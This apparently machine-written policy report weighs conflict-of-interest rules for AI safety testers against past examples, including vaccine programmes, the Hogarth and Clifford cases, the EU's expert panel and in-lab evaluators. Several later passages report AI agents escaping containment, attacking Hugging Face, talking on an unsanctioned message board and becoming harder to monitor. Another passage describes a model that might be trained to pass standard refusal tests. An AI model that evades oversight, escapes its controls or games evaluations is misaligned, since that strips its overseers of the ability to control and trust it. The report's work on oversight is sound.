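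The SEC figures also allow a rough check on the invented oversight case, in which an extra 1.6 per cent chance of missing a danger cancelled the benefit of starting eight weeks sooner. Review teams with a tie missed 13 to 16 percentage points more of the known errors than teams without one. If one AI model in ten had a serious danger, and former employees were worse at spotting it by the same margin, each model would carry an extra 1.3 to 1.6 per cent chance of a miss, which is close to the break-even point. But this would apply only when recruits tested their old company's models, and nobody knows whether people overlook a dangerous model as readily as an accounting error.

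ProMarket's *New Research Shows the Revolving Door Costs Taxpayers Billions* (2025) describes a large study of American government contracts. The researchers searched the careers of over 420,000 people in top corporate jobs for former officials of 187 federal agencies. They concluded that the revolving door costs taxpayers billions, but a company that wins more contracts after hiring an official may have gained someone who writes better bids, as well as someone who favoured it while in office.

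All these studies were of established institutions, where officials and companies deal with each other for decades. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) argue in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that the two sides need no explicit bargain, because they can tell from past behaviour and industry norms what they could gain. A new institute has no past behaviour to go by, so such an understanding may take a few years to form, although recruits who have spent their careers in an industry already know its norms.

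The studies also depended on large numbers of similar decisions. An official might approve 63 per cent of requests from most companies but 73 per cent from a future employer, a bias about as large as the patent examiners'. A researcher would need roughly 340 decisions about the future employer and 340 about other companies to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. The Vaccine Taskforce chose seven vaccines, which is too few for this kind of analysis.

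## Do disclosure, divestment and recusal rules work?

A crash programme makes too few decisions for anyone to measure whether conflict-of-interest rules made its recruits fairer. But each rule targets a particular tie, such as a salary or a shareholding, and it is usually possible to find out what happened to that tie. By this test, divestment worked well when governments insisted on it. Disclosure did little unless somebody acted on it, and recusal failed when a person's interest overlapped with too much of the job. None of the rules did much to change how recruits thought or what companies told the state.

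### Letting companies pay

A company salary is an official's most direct tie to industry, and American law has long forbidden it. Congress passed the ban on 3 March 1917, a month before the United States entered the First World War, according to the legislative history on CustomsMobile. The current version, in GovInfo's *Salary of Government officials and employees payable only by United States*, generally makes it a crime for federal officials to take "any salary, or any contribution to or supplementation of salary" for their government work from anyone but the government. An executive whose company keeps paying him for that work therefore needs an exemption.

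An exemption can carry conditions. In 1942 Donald Nelson's executives still drew pay from their companies, and the main safeguard was that he had to answer for their results.

President Harry Truman set the rules for unpaid executives in government during the Korean War, though as a senator he had objected to such men drawing company salaries. Section 710(b) of the Defense Production Act of 1950 let the government employ people "of outstanding experience and ability without compensation". *Executive Order 10182*, which Truman signed that November, exempted them from several conflict-of-interest laws, including the ban on outside pay. But an executive could not negotiate or sign government contracts with his employer or any business in which he had a financial interest, or act on their applications for help. For two years after leaving, he could not pursue claims against the government over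 matters he had been responsible for.

The agency head had to certify in writing that the job needed outstanding experience and that no qualified person would do it full time on a government salary. The agency also had to file the executive's name, post and employer where the public could inspect them.

These conditions were stricter than Nelson's, but they were aimed at dealings with one company. An executive from a copper firm could not decide that firm's application for help, but he could help write the rules for allocating copper among all users. Emanuel Celler's subcommittee later found executives running much of a Commerce Department agency's dealings with their own industries, and the order would have allowed a good deal of this. The order also required any outside salary to come from the executive's existing employer, which kept other companies from paying him but preserved the tie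 that Truman had once complained about.

Congress tightened the law in August 1955. According to the legislative history in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4560*, unpaid executives then had to publish the name of every company in which they held shares or a directorship, or had held them in the 60 days before their appointment, and report changes every six months. In 1992 Congress replaced these requirements with a reference to the government's general disclosure rules, and in 2009 it removed the special exemption from the conflict-of-interest laws.

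A company can still pay an expert it lends to the federal government for a few months. Public Citizen's *Special Government Employee Status of Moncef Slaoui, Operation Warp Speed* (2020) explains that the ban does not apply to special government employees, a category for outside experts who serve for up to 130 days a year.

### What Slaoui sold and what he kept

The health department hired Moncef Slaoui, an Operation Warp Speed adviser, through a consulting firm, Advanced Decision Vectors, so he was not even a special government employee. An ordinary federal employee in his position would have had to disclose his holdings, then sell those that conflicted with the job or stay out of decisions affecting them, but contractors can keep such holdings. The department released the contract only after journalists, campaigners and members of Congress had asked questions, according to NPR's *After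 Months Of Questions, A Key Operation Warp Speed Adviser's Contract Emerges*. The contract put his fee at $1,000 rather than the well-known $1, but the department said that he would never invoice for it.

Slaoui did cut his ties to Moderna by leaving its board and selling shares worth $12 million, ProPublica reported. He also promised to donate to cancer research any gain in the shares' value between the evening before his appointment was announced and the sale. He then had nothing to gain from helping Moderna, at least through those shares.

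But Slaoui kept about $10 million of shares in GSK, where he had worked for 29 years. "I won't leave those shares because that's my retirement," he said. The contract required him to give the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, any gain above the average for an index of drug companies. If GSK's shares rose by 15 per cent while the index rose by 10 per cent, he would owe about $500,000 and keep $1 million. The formula dealt with the risk that he would favour GSK over its rivals, but he could still profit from a decision that helped the whole industry.

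He could also put off the donation until both he and his wife had died. He was 61 and she was 50, so the research agency might have waited decades. Democrats on the House committee that obtained the records called the promise "toothless".

ProPublica reported that the same records showed a holding in Lonza, which made Moderna's vaccine under contract. The department told the committee's chairman, James Clyburn, that Slaoui had left Lonza's board before receiving any shares. People were still arguing about it in September, though a public disclosure form would probably have settled the question in May.

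### The inspector general's decision

Public Citizen and another campaign group asked the health department's inspector general to rule that Slaoui was a special government employee. Experts in that category face looser rules than ordinary staff, but the rules still cover conflicts of interest and financial disclosure. The inspector general refused because the vaccine programme would probably last longer than 130 days, according to The Hill's *Trump vaccine czar will not be required to disclose pharma ties*. In the decision letter, the office wrote that it could not call the department's choice of another arrangement unreasonable.

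Oddly, Slaoui ended up with fewer obligations because his job was long, although the time limit reserves the looser rules for short jobs. The department could have made him an ordinary employee, or given him a first appointment of 130 days. Even if he had worked every day from 18 May, that appointment would have lasted until late September, by which time the government had ordered vaccines from both Pfizer and GSK's partnership with Sanofi. Public Citizen noted that the department can grant these experts written waivers. With a waiver, Slaoui could have kept his GSK shares and still had to disclose the rest.

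The department also argued that Slaoui did not commit the government to any spending. A board of cabinet secretaries and White House officials approved the programme's investments each week. Slaoui was franker in an interview: "I'm not a decision-maker. But of course, there is significant influence." Someone who can influence a $2 billion order may profit from it whether or not he signs the contract, so the conflict rules ought to apply to him.

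Slaoui said it was "extremely painful" that anybody would think he had taken the job to enrich himself or his former colleagues. He said the department's career ethics officers had found that he complied with its standards. But they had judged him as a contractor, and his critics mainly objected to the government hiring him as one.

### Who reads the disclosures

Disclosure leaves a tie in place and relies on someone else to act on it. Two other advisers to Operation Warp Speed, William Erhardt and Rachel Harrigan, told the health department that they owned shares in Pfizer. The department certified that the companies they had invested in were not involved in products to combat Covid, although Pfizer was by then the leading vaccine developer. Clyburn wrote that the certificates appeared to be inaccurate, and the department declined to comment on them. On this evidence, nobody made proper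 use of what the advisers had disclosed.

In Britain, the business department told the National Audit Office that its personnel staff and the Vaccine Taskforce's programme managers shared the register of conflicts every week. That is frequent enough to keep someone with a new shareholding out of the next negotiation. By December 2020, 38 people had registered conflicts, but the auditors did not describe the conflicts or say how many people had stood aside because of them. If Bingham was right that nobody on the taskforce was involved with a Covid vaccine company, many of the 38 may have declared something minor. A second column in the register showing what officials did about each conflict would be more informative than the total.

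It also matters who can see the list of holdings. From the 1950s to 1992, unpaid executives serving under the Defense Production Act had to publish the names of the companies they held shares in. Slaoui had no such duty in 2020, although he was advising on much larger purchases than most of those executives could have handled. Members of Congress obtained details of his holdings about four months after he started, by which time the government had placed most of its early orders.

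### Why Hogarth's price dates from June 2023

Ian Hogarth had invested in four companies that fell directly within the work of the British AI taskforce he was to chair, the forerunner of AISI: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his shares in the first three and arranged to receive no personal gain from Stability AI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025). He also sold his stake in another AI company, Faculty, although the department had decided that Faculty lay outside the taskforce's work.

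He sold the shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, rather than their value at the time of sale. Suppose a chair holds shares worth £1 million on appointment and sells them a year later, when they are worth £5 million. At the market price, the chair would make £4 million while leading the government's work on that company. People could reasonably wonder whether the chair had helped cause the rise, even if he or she had done nothing to cause it. With the price fixed at the date of appointment, the chair receives £1 million however well the company does, and so has no financial reason to help it or to delay the sale.

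Hogarth probably gave up a large gain, because Anthropic's value has risen so much since 2023. New investment would have shrunk his percentage of the company, but any stake he had kept would still be worth far more than it was in 2023.

Fixing the price also saves time. In the invented oversight case, the divestment rule delayed an AI institute by two weeks. If the institute had fixed the price on the recruits' first day, the recruits could have started at once and sold later. The institute would have kept all eight weeks, worth £160 million. After subtracting £50 million for the remaining bias, it would have gained £110 million instead of £70 million.

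The method has limits. A private company has no daily share price, so somebody has to decide what the shares were worth on the chosen date. It is also easy to find a buyer at the old price if the company has done well, but not if it has done badly. And Hogarth made his declaration under a code for board members of public bodies, so it doesn't show what the engineers who test the models have done with shares from their old jobs.

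Hogarth remained a partner in Plural, an investment firm. He agreed to take no part in the firm's decisions about companies directly within the institute's work, or in government purchases from companies in which he had a financial interest. He could still hold a small passive stake in such a company through a collective fund.

Kate Bingham also stayed at her investment firm, SV Health Investors, while she chaired the Vaccine Taskforce. Officials examined her activities before confirming the appointment, and the Cabinet Office approved their findings. She left the board of a biotechnology company and an Oxford University advisory board, partly to free up time. None of SV's funds could invest in Covid vaccine companies during her term. The firm also managed a listed fund, International Biotechnology Trust, which stopped buying and selling vaccine shares in 2020 and for 12 months after she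 left.

A freeze like this prevents a fund from trading on what its manager learns in government, but it does not remove an existing interest, because the fund keeps any vaccine shares it already holds. It can also be expensive for people who never took a government job. Vaccine companies made up a significant part of the biotechnology share index that the trust wanted to keep in line with, and during the freeze it could not adjust its holdings as their prices moved. Bingham wrote that the trust lost its neutral position as a result.

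### Clifford's two jobs

Matt Clifford, a former adviser to the prime minister on AI, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that he intended to take a job at Anthropic. They decided he could hold both roles if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit the company and did not let it profit from what he learned at ARIA. The department's most senior official agreed the terms in August, according to a letter to MPs from the science minister, Chris McDonald (2026).

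The news became public on 2 September. Two days later Dame Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote in its *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) that Clifford was taking a global lobbying role and had "a clear conflict of interest". He resigned from ARIA on 6 September, saying that he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work.

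Nobody has shown that Clifford helped Anthropic from his post at ARIA. The arrangement failed because his interest affected too much of the job. Onwurah pointed out that much of the research ARIA funds concerns AI or uses it. A chair can leave the room for one grant application, but he cannot do the job properly if he has to leave for a large part of the agenda. Even decisions about other companies, or about computing equipment for universities, might affect Anthropic.

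The government then let Clifford stay until 6 November while it looked for a successor, on stricter terms. He had to stay out of discussions that could influence the AI sector in ways that disproportionately benefited Anthropic. He could not use his position to help the company raise money or improve its public profile, and ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how the terms were working. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during those two months. That removed one temptation, but a public research funder could not start working with a leading AI company because of its own chair's next job.

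Onwurah had asked whether any conflict was too serious for recusal to manage. McDonald's reply did not describe one, though the minister had asked officials to look at ways of strengthening the process. ARIA's experience suggests that, before appointing someone, officials could count how many of the last year's decisions the candidate would have had to miss. Recusal might work well if it was one in fifty, but if it was one in three, the candidate should give up the interest or the job.

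### The ties that rules miss

The rules work best on current interests. A government can stop a salary or require a sale of holdings, and anyone can check whether it has happened. The rules only partly cover future interests, because a register can't list a job that nobody has offered yet. Officials could not set terms for Clifford's move until they heard about it, and by then he intended to accept.

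| Rule | Money at stake now | A job or profit later | Shared outlook | What companies tell the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on company pay | Ends the salary, unless there is an exemption | Lets the recruit go back | No effect | No effect |
| Disclosure | Reveals it to those who can see the register | Only after the recruit reports a plan | No effect | No effect |
| Sale at a fixed price | Removes the shares and any later gain | No effect on the next job | No effect | No effect |
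| Recusal | Works if few decisions are affected | Works only if the next employer is known | Little effect | May remove the person best able to check a claim |
| Freeze on trading | Leaves existing holdings in place | Delays some profits | No effect | No effect |

The 12 months that Bingham's firm waited to trade after she left gave some protection against future profit, because much of what she had learned would have been out of date by then. The Korean War order's two-year bar covered only claims against the government, so an executive could go straight back to his company and help it win new contracts. None of the three main requirements in Hogarth's agreement restricts where he works next.

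No rule in these cases deals with a shared outlook, and it is hard to imagine one that could. Toynbee's accountants were lenient towards their old firms even with no money at stake, so making them sell shares would not have helped. A government would also learn little by asking recruits to list the assumptions they had picked up at work, as it asks them to list their investments. It has to rely on other people instead, such as the medicines regulators who judged the vaccines separately from the buyers.

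The rules on confidential information mostly concern leaks out of government. Hogarth and Clifford both had to keep what they learned in office from benefiting outside interests. This protects the state and the companies' rivals, but on control of information, the critics worry that a company may tell the state too little. The chair's promise of secrecy does not oblige an AI company to explain how it trained a model. Recusal can make this worse if it excludes the only official who would spot a misleading answer.

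### Would strict rules drive people away?

Nelson's complaint that the Truman Committee was frightening businessmen away is weak evidence, since hundreds of them served anyway. The US Office of Government Ethics argues more carefully, in a passage Public Citizen quotes, that the government sometimes cannot get the expertise it needs if experts must "forego their private professional lives" for a temporary job. That is why special government employees have looser rules.

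Slaoui is the best example on that side. He told officials that he could not take the job if he had to sell his GSK shares, and he may well have meant it. But he was willing to sell a larger holding in Moderna and give up several board seats. He objected to one part of the rules, and the government could have looked for a way round that part while still applying the rest. In October 2020 Senator Elizabeth Warren and other members of Congress told him they would not object to his serving if he resolved his financial conflicts, according to her office's *Warren and Porter Urge Investigation into Abuse of Contracting Law* (2020).

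Bingham and Hogarth both accepted tight restrictions, but they are a biased sample because anyone who turned down a post over the rules would not appear in the record. Both could also afford the sacrifice, while a 30-year-old engineer who plans to buy a house with their shares might not be able to. Selling the shares at their price on the day of appointment would be easier for such a person to accept than giving them up, although they would still lose any later rise.

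Speed is a weaker reason for avoiding the rules. Franklin Turner, a government-contracts lawyer, told NPR that hiring Slaoui on contract was probably quicker than putting him through the federal ethics process. In Britain, the health secretary approached Bingham on 5 May 2020 and she had a letter of appointment by 15 May, so officials finished the checks, which she called "thorough and impressive", within about ten days. The American government could presumably have moved as fast for the head of a programme on which it was about to spend billions.

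Under the Korean War order, the agency had to certify that it could not fill the post with a qualified person on a government salary, which was a sensible test of the objection. A modern version could require officials to say whom else they had approached and which condition each had refused. If four good candidates had turned down the job over the same rule, that would be a strong case for changing it. Somebody outside the department would need to check the answers, since a department that can wrongly certify that Pfizer had nothing to do with Covid products could probably also wrongly certify that nobody else was available.

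## How far can the state do without the firms?

A state can find a good deal of expertise outside the industry if it has time to look and the companies are not too far ahead, so a government that says nobody else can do a job is sometimes wrong. During the Second World War, the United States got much of its military research from universities. In 2026, the European Commission appointed 60 expert advisers on AI, none of whom may work for an AI company while they serve. But hiring testers does not give them the right to examine a company's model.

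### What universities could do in 1940

In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who had been a senior administrator at MIT, persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee for military research. A year later the committee became part of a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Bush also led. OSRD mostly paid universities and companies to do research under contract, so thousands of scientists worked on weapons without joining either the government or a manufacturer.

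Physicists at MIT's Radiation Laboratory started work on short-wave radar in November 1940. By early January they were getting echoes from buildings across the river, and the laboratory eventually employed almost 4,000 people. The work suited a university because the technology was so new that no company had much of a lead. Physicists at the University of Birmingham had invented its key component, the cavity magnetron, earlier in 1940. Companies still had to manufacture the radar sets.

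Universities had interests of their own. Karl Compton, MIT's president, ran the part of Bush's committee that dealt with radar, and MIT became OSRD's largest university contractor. The Truman Committee would have criticised a company president in the same position, though MIT may well have been the best place for the work.

In AI, companies are far ahead of universities. According to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector, and the academics who stay behind rely on companies for computing power. Even a professor who takes no salary from a company may need its goodwill to run an experiment. A government could buy the computing time instead. This would free academics to choose their own questions, but it would not show them how a company had trained its latest model.

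### Officials, outside evaluators and better pay

Existing officials are most useful when the state already does similar work itself. An executive order of June 2026 directed the US Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA already employs people to break into networks, so the government hardly needs recruits from AI companies for this work.

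But intelligence agencies prefer to keep their results secret. The order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments, even with the developers, according to a letter from the Office of Sen. Ted Budd (2026). Budd, a Republican, had read reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, because outside researchers build on the results.

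Independent evaluators publish more. METR, a California nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. It reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. But METR still draws on industry experience, since its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. It also depended on OpenAI for the agents' records, which no one else could have provided.

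A commercial evaluator also has to worry about losing clients. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a blueprint for a new industry of private assessors. It points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government-run assessments could be faster and more independent. If an assessor earned equal fees from all five, losing one would cost it a fifth of its income.

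Higher public pay would help the state keep its experts. Raising AISI's pay ceiling from £145,000 to £400,000 for 50 specialists would cost up to £13 million a year, about a fifth of the institute's budget. That might persuade a head of testing to stay longer than 24 months, and would reduce the influence of the job they might take next. It would not remove past ties to industry, since many applicants would presumably come from the same companies.

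### Sixty experts who may not work for an AI company

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires the Commission to appoint a scientific panel of independent experts to advise its AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. The Commission opened applications on 16 June 2025, closed them in September and appointed 60 people on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The process took 50 weeks, whereas Kate Bingham had her letter of appointment within ten days of first being approached.

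According to the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), a panel member may not be employed by an AI provider, or have a contract with one, when applying or at any time during the two-year term. Members must also declare their current investments and any jobs, advisory posts and research funding from the past five years. The Commission publishes these declarations.

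An earlier, stricter draft provided that experts "shall not have financial or other interests" in an AI provider, according to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel*. The final test covers only employment and contracts, and shares need only be declared. The Act still requires experts to be independent, so the Commission could presumably reject someone with a large shareholding. A professor whose department takes an AI company's money would also pass the test if they declared it.

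The rule also allows people who have left the industry. Panel members Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI, and Karl Tuyls used to work at Google DeepMind. The panel is therefore a test of recruiting people without current employment ties to the industry, but not of recruiting people without industry experience.

Before the Commission appointed the scientific panel, people disagreed about whether it could find enough good experts without industry ties. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) argued that the Commission should eliminate conflicts of interest because nobody could manage them. ICCL wrote that AI companies had spent years funding academics and think tanks as an indirect way to influence enforcers. It thought the Commission could easily find excellent people without such ties. Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI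 Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, replied in effect that the best experts often have some connection to industry, such as a research grant or a contract to test a model by attacking it. Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, thought this acceptable if enough of the panel had no such connection.

Zenner worried more about the nationality rules. At least four-fifths of the members had to come from the EU or three neighbouring countries, and each country was to have between one and three members if it had a suitable candidate. Zenner doubted that a country as small as Malta or Cyprus would have an expert on the most advanced AI.

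Hundreds of people applied, and the Commission found a member from every EU country, including Malta and Cyprus. Most members work in universities, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The number of applicants supports ICCL's view that there were enough candidates, but it is little evidence of how good they are. Three members are former company researchers, which suggests that the Commission, like Zenner, valued experience of the industry.

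Keeping out company staff does not guarantee a variety of views. Five of the 60 members, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, work or have worked at one Cambridge research centre, according to the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity. Academics who have spent years working together on the same risks could overlook the same things, as former colleagues from a company might.

The panel is also an easier case than AISI because its members advise part-time. They are paid only for particular tasks, so they can keep their university jobs. An institute that asked the same people to leave those jobs and test models full-time would probably get fewer applicants.

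By late November the panel had supplied questions for the Commission's inquiries to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their controls, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel was still deciding what its first work on model testing should cover, so it is too early to tell whether these experts judge companies more strictly than AISI's recruits do.

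### Access that somebody else can withdraw

AISI sees only what the companies choose to show it, which does not include how they trained their best models. Suppose a model refuses every request for help with a biological weapon. It may have a robust safeguard, or the company may have trained it to refuse questions phrased like those in the standard tests. Without seeing the training data, even a brilliant tester has to guess where to look for weaknesses.

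In September 2026 AISI found that its access to new models depended on the US government as well as on the companies' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, drawing on press reports, write that the White House asked the leading American laboratories to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days. This was a long delay for an institute that had reported on Mythos within a week of its announcement, and hiring better testers would not have shortened it.

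The need for goodwill can also make a tester reluctant to publish bad news. Suppose AISI finds a flaw, and publishing the company's name would do £5 million of good by warning its customers. Suppose too that there is a one in twenty chance that the company takes offence and withholds its models for a year, and that a year's access is worth £200 million to public safety. The expected loss is £10 million. A director who cared only about safety would leave the name out. (These figures are invented.)

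The institute could avoid publicly contradicting a company without its director having to lie. It could send the finding to the company privately, describe a group of models together, or wait until a new version had made the report less awkward. Each of these can be the right thing to do, but after several years the public might know of hardly any cases in which the institute had contradicted a company, and other companies would have learned what to expect.

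There is no public evidence that a company has punished AISI for a finding. To look for it, an investigator could list the institute's harshest reports and check whether the company concerned provided its next model later than usual or with less time for testing. Successive drafts of the reports would be even more useful because, if companies see them before publication, the investigator could note which passages disappeared and who had asked for the change.

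Open-weight models would provide a comparison, because AISI can download them without permission and so has no access to lose by criticising them. If it published serious flaws in open models quickly and by name, but reported equally serious flaws in closed models late or anonymously, fear of losing access would be a likely reason. The comparison would have to exclude flaws that would help attackers, since these may call for different disclosure anyway: a closed model's developer can fix it for every user, but an open model can't be recalled.

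Budd's letter praises the American centre for publishing security weaknesses in open models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The centre did not need DeepSeek's cooperation, but the United States also had political reasons to publicise the faults of Chinese AI, so the comparison needs care.

### What a regulator can refuse

Drug regulators also depend on companies for information, since the companies run most of the trials. But a drug company can't sell a drug if it withholds the data, so every week of delay costs it money. An AI company that ignores AISI might lose some good publicity, but nothing else.

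The American war boards had a different kind of power over companies, because they could decide who got steel and copper. The British government has no equivalent power over AI companies, but it expects to buy a lot of AI. It could require any company that wanted a public contract to let AISI test its model and see how the company had trained it. This might work without a new law, but a company that could earn far more elsewhere might turn down the contract, as vaccine makers could have done with a country of Britain's size.

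The European Union is a much larger market than Britain, and since 2 August 2026 it has had the legal powers that Britain lacks. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, and if a company refuses, it can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Yet the unit that uses these powers had 36 people when they took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Britain's AISI has about three times as many technical staff.

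So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic to report every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what they had changed. In November it asked for more information, including about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A company that must answer cannot stay silent as easily as one that is helping AISI voluntarily, but somebody still has to notice if the answer is incomplete.

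An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also summarises, criticises the law's most demanding duties for resting on what companies declare about themselves. It asks the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for example on computing power and test results. The scientific panel can help a little, because one of its members can ask the Commission to demand information from a company if at least a third of the panel (20 people) agrees. But the AI Office may refuse after considering the company's trade secrets, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025).

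Three American bills would create similar powers in the Commerce Department, and all three would let the government block a dangerous model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, under which a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Drug approval works in a similar way. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

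Powers like these increase the need for experts. The Institute for Security and Technology observed that a requirement for approval "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If the centre could test only three of ten new models properly, it would have to delay the other seven or approve them largely on the companies' word. Ministers or officials under pressure from the industry would probably approve them.

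### Evaluators inside the companies

Testing a model just before release can be too late. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face broke out of a test environment inside the company, and a tester waiting for a release would have missed the breakout. This is the best argument for placing evaluators in the laboratories, where they could watch models during training and internal use.

Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from early December 2026, would use government evaluators. Its three sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, had announced it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, long enough to recruit widely and train people who have never worked for an AI company.

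Other American proposals would have the companies hire their own auditors. Under the June draft of the Great American AI Act, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed private auditor. The auditor would get access to company materials and report to CAISI, and could lose its licence for a material failure of independence, according to Rep. Trahan's office. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

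A licence gives an auditor's independence some protection, but the auditor still has to please the company enough to keep the contract. In a letter to senators, the American campaign group ARI and its allies asked for mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026). They complained that companies' voluntary transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

Some company leaders also want evaluators in the laboratories. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) mentions that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for independent ones. But supporting evaluators does not settle what they could do about a dangerous model. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress was much weaker than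 the FRONTIER Act and might even make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now.

An evaluator who works inside a company doesn't have to rely on what its managers choose to report. But the evaluator also eats lunch with the people whose work is under review, and James Kwak's argument about bank regulators suggests that this could affect the evaluator's judgment. Someone who has seen how hard a team worked to fix a flaw may find it difficult to write that the fix is inadequate.

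Employing its own inspectors does not guarantee that the state will catch a firm's failures. In 1943 the Truman Committee reported that a Wright Aeronautical plant at Lockland, Ohio, had been producing defective aircraft engines, although the Army had its own inspectors there. A military court later convicted three Army officers of neglect of duty. Letting the company employ the inspectors can be worse. The American aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on its behalf, before two of the airliners crashed and killed 346 people. A congressional inquiry found that some of these employees had known of problems and not told the regulator.

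The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at nuclear power stations since the late 1970s. It limits how long they can stay at one site and sends other inspectors to check the same plant. AI evaluators could rotate in a similar way, and with five laboratories it would be easy to avoid assigning them to a former employer. Companies would object that rotating evaluators carry secrets from one rival to the next. Banning evaluators from joining any AI company for a year or two after they leave the job would partly answer this objection, but it would also make the job harder to fill.

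A government evaluator working inside a company is probably more independent than a tester at AISI, because the company cannot end the arrangement after a bad report. An auditor the company hires would be just as close to its staff and could also lose the contract.

The government could check whether its evaluators were becoming too friendly with the companies. A second team, working elsewhere, could test a sample of the same models without seeing the first team's ratings. If the first team rated flaws as less serious the longer it stayed at a company, and the second team's ratings did not change, the government should move the first team.

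Putting ten evaluators in each of five laboratories would take 50 people. At $400,000 each, their pay would total $20 million a year, twice CAISSI's current budget.
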